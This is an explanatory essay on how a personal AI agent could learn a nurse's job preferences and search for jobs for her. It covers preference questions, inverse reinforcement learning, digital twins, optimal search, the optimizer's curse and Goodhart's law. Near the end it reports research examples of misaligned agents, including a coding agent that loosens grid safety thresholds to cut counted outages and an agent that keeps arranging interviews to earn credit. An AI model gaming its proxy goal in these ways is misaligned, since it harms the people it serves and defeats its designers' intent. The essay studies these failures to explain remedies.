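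Some systems ask all their questions at the start. One example in *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is GATE, which opens with an interview of free-form questions. But a standing mandate lasts for months, and nobody can foresee at the start everything that will matter later. Wu and colleagues therefore studied whether agents ask useful questions while working on other tasks. In their opening example, a user avoids crowded or loud events but has never said so. If the agent asks about this during an earlier, related task, it can later decline an invitation to such an event for her instead of accepting it.

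In one study, researchers invented 20 users with 284 standing preferences between them, and had a language model play each user. Each agent first handled a series of everyday tasks for a user and could ask her questions as it worked. The user then went offline, and the agent faced new tasks that each depended on one of her unspoken preferences. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed between 15.0% and 23.7% of these later tasks. When the researchers told them the relevant preference, they passed between 82.5% and 96.7%. The models could usually act on a preference they knew, but they had usually failed to learn it during the earlier tasks.

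When the researchers told the models that they could ask about lasting preferences, six of the eight still asked no more than about one such question every seven sessions. When the researchers required a question in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about a preference that the later tasks required. Neither instruction closed more than 15.5% of the gap for any model.

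These figures overstate how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. The researchers kept a test task only if an agent without the preference usually failed it, and they counted a sensible question as a miss if it wasn't about one of the user's fourteen or so listed preferences. Real users also volunteer information and change their minds. Still, these models seldom asked about things they would need later, and chose their questions badly when they had to ask.

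Even a well-chosen question can get a poor answer. If the nurse has no settled preference between extra pay and free evenings, she may give a different answer next week. Her behavior over the past two years may look like firmer evidence.

### Watching behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from her choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and learns to behave in ways that score highly. In the inverse problem, the program observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer her reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this requires a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

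The simplest model assumes that people always choose the option they value most. Another model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It assumes that people choose better options more often, and that they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If one job is worth 2 to the nurse, another is worth 1, and β is 1, she picks the better job 73% of the time.

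The agent sees only the 73%. It would see the same figure if the two jobs differed in value by 2 and β were 0.5, because only the product of the two numbers affects her choices. From those choices alone, it cannot tell a mild preference and careful choosing from a strong preference and careless choosing. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that picking the simplest explanation that fits does not solve this problem. A nurse who keeps passing over night jobs may dislike nights and be choosing sensibly, or she may be someone who would thrive on nights and is choosing badly.

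According to Skalse and Abate, the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any standard model of it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and examines whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred goal.

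### Three ignored night shifts

Suppose the agent assigns a 50% probability to the nurse disliking night shifts, and she then ignores three listings for night-shift jobs. Assume that people who dislike nights ignore such a listing 90% of the time, and that other people ignore it 60% of the time, because most people ignore most advertisements. Each ignored listing then multiplies the odds that she dislikes nights by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After three, the odds are 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

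Now suppose the agent wrongly assumes that other people ignore such a listing only 30% of the time. Each ignored listing then multiplies the odds by 3, so after three listings they are 27 to 1 and the agent's belief is 96%, even though the nurse has done the same thing in both cases. At 77% the agent might still mention a good night job, while at 96% it might drop night jobs from the search. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be for her.

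More ignored listings make the error worse. After six, the agent's belief that she dislikes nights is 92% on the correct assumption (60%) and 99.9% on the wrong one (30%). Each listing she opens lowers the belief, dividing the odds by 7 on the wrong assumption. If she has nothing against nights and opens four listings in ten, the agent will slowly discover its mistake. But if she is busy and opens only three in ten, then after fifty listings she has ignored 35 and opened 15, and the agent puts the odds that she dislikes nights at about 10,000 to 1. Had it assumed 60%, the same fifty listings would have reduced its belief to about 0.1%. When she ignores more than about 64% of listings, the agent that assumes 30% grows more certain that she dislikes nights, even though she doesn't.

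An agent that acts on its belief may never reach fifty listings, because once it stops showing the user night jobs, she can't open one and correct the belief.

The agent could check its assumption against her response to day-shift listings. If she ignores six in ten of those as well, 30% was a poor guess. It should also consider whether she decided on each of the three listings separately. If she skipped them all at a glance, they count as one observation, and on the correct assumption its belief should rise only to 60%. Even then, the agent has learned only that she dislikes night shifts, and that dislike might fade if she knew more about a particular job.

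### When behaviour follows impulse

The nurse's clicks might also mislead the agent more systematically. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who concludes that the guest loves crisps will refill the bowl, but the guest may want it moved out of reach.

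Their mathematical model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. Suppose the nurse is reading job listings. Each listing appeals to System 1 with probability p, and if it does, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue. While the listings are still useful to her, they are worth v each on average. To read each one, she gives up something else she could do with the time, which is worth W. After each listing, further ones remain useful with probability q. Otherwise, all later listings are worth nothing to her.

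The expected number of listings she reads, T, and her expected net benefit, S, are then:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the useful part of the session and the second covers the part in which she keeps reading on impulse. If S would be negative, System 2 foresees this and she doesn't start reading. The table gives the results for v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8 as the listings become more "moreish", the paper's word for a higher p.

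| Probability p that a listing appeals to impulse | Listings she reads | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

An agent that judges its success by how much she reads will aim for the third row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a system can change only p, the selection that keeps the user longest leaves her with no net benefit. The system's designers would see her usage rise steadily and then collapse when she gives up.

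Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the listings improve, v and q rise, and she reads more because she is getting more out of them. In both cases the agent sees only that she is reading more, so it cannot tell whether she is better off.

The system in the model sells no advertising, and its only goal is to benefit its user. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a browser plug-in working only for the user would make the same mistake if it reordered content based only on her activity. A personal agent is in the same position, so its loyalty would not protect the nurse from this mistake.

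The model describes how such a failure would work but doesn't measure how common it is among real users. It also assumes that the forward-looking self has the person's real preferences, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object to. An agent can guard against the error without settling that dispute, because even a little of another kind of evidence helps. For example, it could ask the nurse a week later whether she was glad to have seen a particular listing.

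The agent could also tell the nurse what it has inferred. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a program inferred which features mattered to people from their choices between pairs of options. In one version, it put its three strongest inferences into words, and the participant confirmed or removed each one. The nurse's agent might write, "You avoid night work," and she could delete this because her reason for avoiding those three jobs was that they were too far away. This works as long as she knows her own reasons.

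### Keeping a memory of the user

An agent with a standing mandate needs to remember what it learned from earlier questions and choices. It can store notes about the user and add the relevant ones to the language model's input when a new task comes up.

These notes need not be long. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). With the full interview, the model matched 69.4% of the person's answers. It matched 68.7% with a bullet-point summary, and 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of the transcript.

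Picking the right note is harder. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses data from people who each answered 500 questions, and suggests that the main difficulty is knowing which earlier answers matter for a new question and how they should affect the prediction. When the night job comes up, the nurse's refusals of weekend shifts are relevant, but her agent might retrieve only her complaint about the rent.

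Notes also go out of date. When Park and colleagues asked the same people the same questions two weeks later, only 79.5% of the answers matched. Some of the differences probably came from careless answers rather than changes of mind, but a memory of past answers cannot predict those either. Even wishes about end-of-life care can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' preferences about such care were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

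An agent can also save a guess to memory as if it were a fact. Suppose it saves "dislikes nights" without the 77% or the three ignored listings behind it. When it reads this note in June, it can't tell whether the nurse said so or it inferred this itself. A note such as "ignored three night listings in February, never asked why" would take up little more space and show the agent what it still needs to find out.

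### Predicting from similar people

An agent has few notes on a new user, but it can start from what similar people want. Medicine offers a human baseline for predicting what someone else wants, because relatives often have to decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and co-authors, combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among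 older adults* reports that the surrogates in this review were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about dementia. An agent may similarly be less accurate about what the nurse would want in a city where she has never lived than about what she wants in her present life.

Even when surrogates predict correctly, they may be relying little on what they know about the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than the 68% in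 the review, probably because these scenarios were easier.

High overall accuracy can hide a failure to recognise people with unusual preferences. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. They were right 96% of the time, but nearly all the patients wanted the drug. The surrogates identified only one of the five who would have refused it. Similarly, an agent that assumes every nurse wants to avoid night shifts might be right about most nurses but wrong about its own user.

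A statistical model can predict a person's wishes better than a relative can. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners.

A newer proposal is to train a language model on the patient's own digital records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a dilemma. If the records show what the patient wanted, someone can read them directly, with more context than the model keeps. If they don't, the model at best relies on what people in general want and makes this sound personal. An agent could mislead the nurse in the same way by telling her, "You would love this job," when it only has evidence of what the average nurse likes.

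In a middle case, the records contain clues to the answer but don't state it. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone says that she is a full-time student, a model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. A nurse's agent has to make many such inferences, because it would take her far too long to check hundreds of vacancies against her own emails.

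### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information a person has supplied to answer questions as that person would. The model also draws on what it has learned about people in general, so tests of twins show how much the personal information adds.

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' work became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a normalised score. The twins were 85% as accurate as the participants were when answering the same questions again two weeks later. Twins given only demographic information, such as age, sex and race, reached about 70% on the same measure.

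The revised paper uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives raw scores for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Predicting the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, and twins with demographic information did barely better, at 60.4%. Twins with both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from the most common answer's score to the 79.5% that people achieved when they repeated the survey. Normalising the scores by dividing them by 79.5% raises 72.8% to 92%, but it also raises the score for the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, to 75%.

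The extra information did not help predict choices with real money at stake. Participants played five economic games, which included deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins with demographic information, 0.29 for twins with the interview and survey, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The twins also came closer than real people to the choice that earns the most money. An agent with the same tendency might give the nurse's 20% pay rise more weight than she would.

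A separate project tested twins on less familiar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) published more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The first twins built from this dataset reached 71.7% accuracy on questions held back for the test, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a particular job. They scored each twin by how close its answer came to the person's. For example, a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833.

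Twins with all the personal information averaged 0.748, those with only demographic information averaged 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. On this measure, adding hundreds of a person's answers to a few demographic facts made almost no difference. The added information helped more with the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, which reflects how well the twins can tell which people will be keener than others. That correlation rose from 0.08 with no personal information to 0.145 with demographics and 0.20 with everything, but even 0.20 is weak.

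The two projects' results differ partly because their questions did. The survey questions were about politics, religion and family, which the interviews had also touched on, while Peng and colleagues used new material from many fields. The newer model may matter too. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests, twins given demographic information matched a generic simulation more often than they matched the person, as in the original test. Twins given the interview and survey matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64%. Current models can therefore learn something about an individual, at least on topics close to what she has already discussed. Judging whether an unfamiliar job in another city would suit her is probably closer to the harder test that Peng and colleagues used.

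*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, gives another reason to be careful with averages. Many of the models stayed close to typical scores whatever they knew about the person. A model that gives everyone a middling score will seldom be far off, so its average error can be low even if it has learned nothing about the individual. GPT-4, now an old model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

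### A predicted answer and a real interest

These tests count a prediction as correct when it matches what the person said or chose, even if she was mistaken. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explicitly states that a useful twin should reproduce a person's characteristic gaps in knowledge and departures from rational choice. An accurate twin of the nurse would turn down an intensive-care post because she has given up on that work. That answer would suit a market researcher, but not an agent trying to find her a better job.

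Doctors and lawyers already separate what a patient would have chosen from what best promotes the patient's well-being. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* calls the first standard substituted judgement and the second the best-interests standard. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Five said they would not use a predictor of the patient's preferences, because they had decided by the patient's best interests. On a BMJ blog, a team that set out to build a predictor for resuscitation described a similar choice, between predicting the instruction that a patient had on file and predicting the one that the patient would have wanted.

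In many cases the two standards overlap. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a defence of personal predictors, observes that if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could just give it. Often none is, and the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. The nurse's choice between a higher salary and more free evenings also depends on how she would weigh them, so a good prediction of this is evidence of what is good for her as well as of what she would answer.

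Unlike these patients, the nurse can still say what she wants. Once she knows the facts about a post, her reply is better evidence of her informed preference than her agent's prediction.

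## How should an agent search, and why can wider search do harm?

The nurse can judge only the jobs that her agent shows her. The agent might read a thousand advertisements in the time she would need for ten, but whether this wider search finds her a better job depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes when it estimates how good each job would be for her.

### From a mandate to a shortlist

Under the nurse's mandate, a search could run like this:

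1. The agent reads the mandate and works out what it covers. "A better job for me" probably means nursing work that she is qualified for and could reach from home.
2. It generates candidates from job boards, hospital websites and people she knows.
3. It discards the posts that she or the law has ruled out.
4. It estimates how good each remaining post would be for her, using what it has learned about her.
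5. It inspects the promising ones more closely, for example by finding the rota or asking the recruiter a question.
6. It stops when another inspection would probably cost more than it gained.
7. It presents what it has found or, if it has the authority, pursues it.

The agent should discard the options its user has ruled out before it estimates the value of the rest. Suppose the nurse has said that she will never again work for the hospital where a manager bullied her. If the agent recorded this only as a low score, a high enough salary could outweigh it and put the hospital back on her list.

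But the agent should filter only on what she has told it and let its guesses affect the estimates, because she can't correct a wrong guess about posts she never sees.

### Background networking

Job boards list only the posts that employers have decided to advertise. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes "background networking", a way to find opportunities earlier. Software helpers would continuously search among the many people they work for, looking for those who would benefit from knowing each other, and would notify them when a match looked especially promising.

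A language model would distil each participant's messages, social media posts and chatbot history into a private "wish profile", and could interview her about the least certain points. A searchable registry would hold what everyone wanted and offered. A search would reveal just enough about a match to show whether it was worth exploring.

Suppose a clinic manager plans to open a daytime diabetes service in the spring. She has told her agent that she will need an experienced nurse but has not written an advertisement. Her agent and the nurse's agent could introduce the two women months before either would have known to look.

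Forethought believes that current AI systems could already support basic versions of such tools. It expects people to pay for introductions much as they pay brokers, although the service would be of little use until enough people had joined. Privacy is a harder problem. The nurse's profile would show that she wants to leave her job, which her employer should not learn. Companies and governments can exploit profiles that are too visible, but complete privacy would let people use them to collude. For example, a group of hospitals might quietly agree to hold down nurses' pay. Forethought suggests filtering who can see which data but says it is unsure how best to solve the problem. Its proposal is a design sketch that has not been tested.

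If something like it worked, the agent would have far more candidates than anyone could look into, so it would need a rule for choosing which to inspect and when to stop.

### When to stop looking

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best rule for a simple version of this problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She can open them in any order, pays a fee for each one she opens, and keeps the single best reward she has found, or what she already had if none beats it. Weitzman mentions job search as an application, with the current job as the fallback.

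The rule gives each box a number, z, which he calls its reservation price. If X is the unknown reward and c is the cost of looking, z is the number that satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. If a searcher already holds a reward worth exactly z, her average gain from opening the box therefore equals what she pays to open it. She should open boxes in descending order of z, and stop once her best reward so far is worth more than the z of every unopened box.

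Suppose a job is worth 10 to the nurse if it has regular daytime hours and nothing otherwise. The advertisement doesn't list the hours, and the agent estimates a 20% chance that they are regular daytime ones. To find out, she would have to spend a morning at the hospital, which is a loss of 1 on the same scale. Then 0.2 × (10 − z) = 1, so z = 5. If her present job is worth 4, the visit is worthwhile, because it improves her position by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average, which is more than the loss of 1. If she already had an offer worth 6, the average improvement would be only 0.8, and the visit would not be worthwhile.

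The rule can recommend a surprising order. Suppose a second post is worth either 5.5 or 4, with equal probability, and costs 0.5 to inspect. It has a higher average value than the first post (4.75 against 2) and costs less to inspect, but its z is only 4.5, so the rule puts it second. With her present job as the fallback, starting with the first post is worth 4.4 on average after costs, and starting with the second is worth 4.35. Starting with the first post is better, even though it is a long shot, because if it succeeds she can stop searching and avoid the cost of inspecting the second.

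Weitzman points out that z does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If a visit shows that the job is dreadful, she turns it down and has lost only the morning. This depends on his assumption that opening a box reveals exactly what is in it. A visit may not reveal that the ward manager shouts at people, in which case a rule that favours long shots will sometimes lead her into a dreadful job. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, studies a searcher who may also take a box without opening it, as an agent would if it accepted a post on the strength of its advertisement. This saves the fee, but the contents may be worth less than expected. With this option, the best order and the best stopping point can both differ from Weitzman's.

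Inspection can also do damage. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance that looking into one option causes an accident that ends the search and destroys every reward, including the fallback. For the nurse, this might happen if her present employer learns of a reference request and she loses both jobs. If the chance of this is 5%, the z of the first post falls from 5 to 3.75, which is less than her present job is worth, so the agent should no longer make the enquiry.

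Several of Weitzman's other assumptions don't hold under a standing mandate. He assumes that boxes stay available, but new posts appear every week and old ones close. He also assumes that rewards are independent, but if one ward is short of staff, the next ward in the same hospital probably is too. Weitzman lists such cases and says that his rule doesn't extend to them easily, though he expects something like it to remain part of any good search.

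The rule also shows why agents will search more widely than people do. If the agent could settle the question about daytime hours by reading a web page, at a cost of 0.01, z would rise from 5 to 9.95, and the agent should keep looking until it finds something almost perfect. In general, when the cost of looking is close to zero, the agent should look at nearly everything. This assumes that looking reveals an option's true value, but an agent that reads web pages gets only an estimate.

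### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the agent's estimates are right on average, but too high for some posts and too low for others. If it picks the post with the highest estimate, that post is more likely than the rest to be one it overrated, so the nurse will probably be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

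The effect appears even when no option is better than the others. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes an example in which every option is worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The highest estimate is then about 0.85 on average with three options, and about 2 with thirty.

Real jobs do differ, so suppose that their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's errors follow the same curve and are independent of the true values. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2.

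The true value and the error vary equally, so on average half of any estimate is true value and half is error. A post that looks worth 2.2 is worth about 1.1. With 100 candidates, the top post looks worth 3.5 and is worth 1.8. With 1,000, it looks worth 4.6 and is worth 2.3.

The nurse's disappointment doubles from 1.1 to 2.3 when the search widens from 10 candidates to 1,000, but the value of the job she gets doubles too. Wider search helps her as long as the errors are random. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. He compares it to the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the work.

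An over-optimistic forecast can still lead the nurse to a bad decision if she compares it with something she knows well, such as her present job. If that job is worth 1.5 and the best of ten new posts looks worth 2.2, she may resign for a job that is really worth 1.1.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ more in true value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the effect look too small. The simulation used three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. When their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally printed, and the option that looks best is the best 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

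### A consideration the agent has left out

Now suppose the agent knows what every post pays and makes no random errors, but ranks the posts by pay alone. In this invented job market, the best-paid posts are also the hardest, with more nights, longer shifts and fewer colleagues. Let p be a post's pay, on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the post's true value to the nurse be

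p − 0.3p²

The second term is hardship, which is small for ordinary posts and grows faster than pay. It subtracts 0.3 at p = 1 and 2.7 at p = 3. The best possible post has p = 1.67 and is worth 0.83. Above p = 3.33, a post is worse for her than one with average pay.

The average true value of the top pick is the average of the highest p, minus 0.3 times the average of its square. For ten candidates this is 1.54 − 0.3 × 2.71, or 0.73. The last column shows what she would get from an agent that also counted hardship.

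| Posts searched | Pay of the top pick | True value of the top pick | True value of the best post on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Here the result is best for her with about fifteen candidates, and searching more widely harms her. With 10,000 candidates, the top pick is worth about −0.6, worse than a post chosen at random (−0.3). The agent's own measure of success keeps rising as the search widens.

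When the agent ranks only ten posts by pay, the nurse loses almost nothing, because few of the posts are extreme enough for hardship to matter much. Someone who tested the agent on short lists would conclude that pay was a good proxy, but the agent would fail when it used pay to search the whole country.

Leaving something out does not always do this much harm. If hardship were unrelated to pay, it would behave like a random error, and wider search would help. If it rose in step with pay and always cancelled 30% of it, the best-paid post would still be the best one. Wider search does harm when the omitted drawback eventually rises faster than the proxy. The figure of 0.3 is invented, and some well-paid posts are pleasant because the hospital is well run. How nurses' pay and working conditions are really related depends on the labour market and could differ between regions.

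The example illustrates Goodhart's law. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the law in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The nurse can learn a good deal about an ordinary post from its pay, but much less about the few posts that an agent selects because their pay is extreme.

### When does an incomplete goal make things worse?

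*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general account of such failures. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot optimizes that goal as far as it can.

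Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes, such as advertising revenue and the diversity of the content, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. The same arithmetic applies to the nurse if the four attributes are her pay, sleep, free evenings and time with her sister. Suppose her pay is 3 and the others are 5 each, for a total of 18. An agent that maximizes only her pay can raise it to 5 without reducing the others, which brings her total to 20, the highest possible. After that, pay can't rise further without reducing the others. If they shrink equally, her total is 18.4 when pay reaches 8. When pay reaches 10, the others are at zero and her total is 10.

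Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. They also prove that the person's loss eventually exceeds any limit, whichever incomplete goal she chose and however the robot pursues it, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough leads to something impossible or bad. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall very low.

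The nurse's case meets these conditions only in part. Employers pay more for unpopular hours, so there is a trade-off. But the law may limit her working week, and she can resign, so there is a limit to how much sleep she can lose. She can also change her mandate, whereas the goal in the model never changes. She should expect a limited loss, but it could still include a year of bad sleep in a city she dislikes.

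A more capable agent would not help if it kept the same goal. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour would be safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent assigned to reduce outages on an electricity grid loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, because most outages are shutdowns of this kind. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But the value of one job does give information about the value of others, and a job-hunting agent is far less capable than the theorem requires. Still, the warning that greater competence can make a flawed goal more harmful also applies to the nurse's agent.

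Pay is also a weak goal because the nurse wants money mostly for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a score that gives even slight credit for a means as well as for the end. In its main example, an agent that maximises such a score keeps collecting a small reward at the intermediate stage and never moves on to the final goal. An agent credited for each interview might similarly keep arranging interviews for the nurse, because they would stop once she accepted a job.

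### Do the remedies work?

The table compares remedies in the two invented job markets, assuming a list of 1,000 posts. In the middle column the agent makes random errors, and in the last it ranks by pay and ignores hardship.

| What the agent does | True value with random errors | True value when it ignores hardship |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top post | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| Shrinks its estimates, then takes the top post | 2.3 | 0.05 |
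| Takes the first post that scores at least one standard deviation above average | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Takes a random post from the top tenth | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| Lets her choose from the top five, with all the facts | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| Lets her choose from five random posts in the top tenth, with all the facts | 2.1 | 0.83 |

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the average by combining it with what the agent would have expected before looking at the post. In the example with random errors, the agent should halve every estimate. The nurse then gets a realistic forecast of 2.3 instead of 4.6, but still gets the same job, because halving every estimate doesn't change their order.

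Shrinking the scores can change which post the agent chooses when it knows some posts better than others. Suppose a post at a hospital it knows well scores 2, with an error variance of 0.25, and a post in a vague agency advertisement scores 3, with an error variance of 3. If true values have a variance of 1, the agent should multiply the first score by 1/(1 + 0.25) and the second by 1/(1 + 3). The scores become 1.6 and 0.75, so the agent should choose the hospital post.

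Companies face the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show versions of a product to random groups of users and launch the winner. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests companies select for launch often overstate the benefit, and proposes a form of shrinking to correct this. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections and finds that the best one depends on how much the options differ. An agent also needs a sensible starting expectation, and readers of Muehlhauser's essay asked where it would come from. The nurse's agent could base it on a record of how its earlier top picks turned out once she had looked into them.

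None of this corrects for the missing consideration. The agent's pay figures were exact, so it had no random error to correct. Even if it halved them out of caution, it would value the top pick at 1.6 when the true value was 0.05.

Stopping at the first post that is good enough does help. Because the agent no longer looks for the most extreme post, a longer list does no harm, and the nurse gets 0.77 instead of 0.05. The result depends on the threshold she sets. If the agent held out for pay three standard deviations above average, the first post to qualify would be worth only about 0.03. If the agent's errors are random, she loses about half of what she could have had by stopping early.

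The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options by the proxy, keeps a top fraction such as the best tenth, and picks one of those at random. A post in the top tenth has ten times the chance it would have in a random draw from the whole list, and the other posts have none. So any kind of bad post, including kinds nobody has thought of, becomes at most ten times as likely. If one post in a thousand is a fraud, the quantilizer picks a fraud at most 1% of the time. An agent that always took the best-paid post might pick a fraud whenever the list contained one, since a fraud can promise any salary. The quantilizer's limit depends on how common frauds are in the list, and if one post in twenty is a fraud, it rises to 50%.

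Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start with a safe default and let the agent lean away from it towards options that score well on the proxy. Under mild conditions, some proxy combined with some moderate amount of leaning does better than the default. In the pay example, the default is a random post, worth −0.3 on average, and the agent multiplies each post's chance of selection by e^(λp), where λ measures how strongly it leans. The average value is then λ − 0.3(1 + λ²), which rises to 0.53 at λ = 1.67 and falls back to −0.3 at twice that λ. An agent that doesn't know how hardship works can't calculate the right λ, bar or fraction, so the designer has to guess how far the proxy can be trusted.

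Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies that apply to the goal itself. One is to keep everything the goal doesn't mention unchanged. The agent would look only for posts with about the same hours, commute and colleagues as the nurse's current one, so higher pay would be a real gain. But the agent would have to know what to keep the same, and the problem arose because nobody had a complete list of what mattered. It would also miss a post with better hours.

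Their other remedy is to let the person revise the goal as things change. Each time, the goal should include what she currently cares about most, and the robot should make only a small change before she looks again. If the robot also wastes nothing, each small change leaves her better off. This suits an agent that makes suggestions, since the nurse can look at a few posts each week and say what is wrong with them. It doesn't suit an agent that accepts jobs for her, because moving to another city is a large change.

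A shortlist lets the nurse use what she knows that the agent's score leaves out. Forethought imagines a negotiating agent that returns with a proposal and an analysis of the trade-offs, and a job-hunting agent could do the same. It might write, "This post pays the most of the five, but it has eight night shifts a month, and the second one has none." The last two rows of the table assume she learns the true value of all five posts, and they don't subtract the time this takes her. Under Weitzman's rule, that time counts against examining each extra post, so it limits how long a shortlist should be.

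The choice of posts matters as much as the explanations. If the agent shows her the five best-paid posts out of 1,000, all five are hard, and the best one for her is the least well paid, worth 0.56. With five random posts from the top tenth, she gets 0.83, nearly the best on the whole list. If the errors were only random, she would do worse with the wider selection (2.1 against 2.9), so a cautious agent could show her three of its top-ranked posts and two that it ranks lower. If she keeps choosing the lower-ranked posts, the agent has evidence that its score leaves out something she cares about.

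## When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

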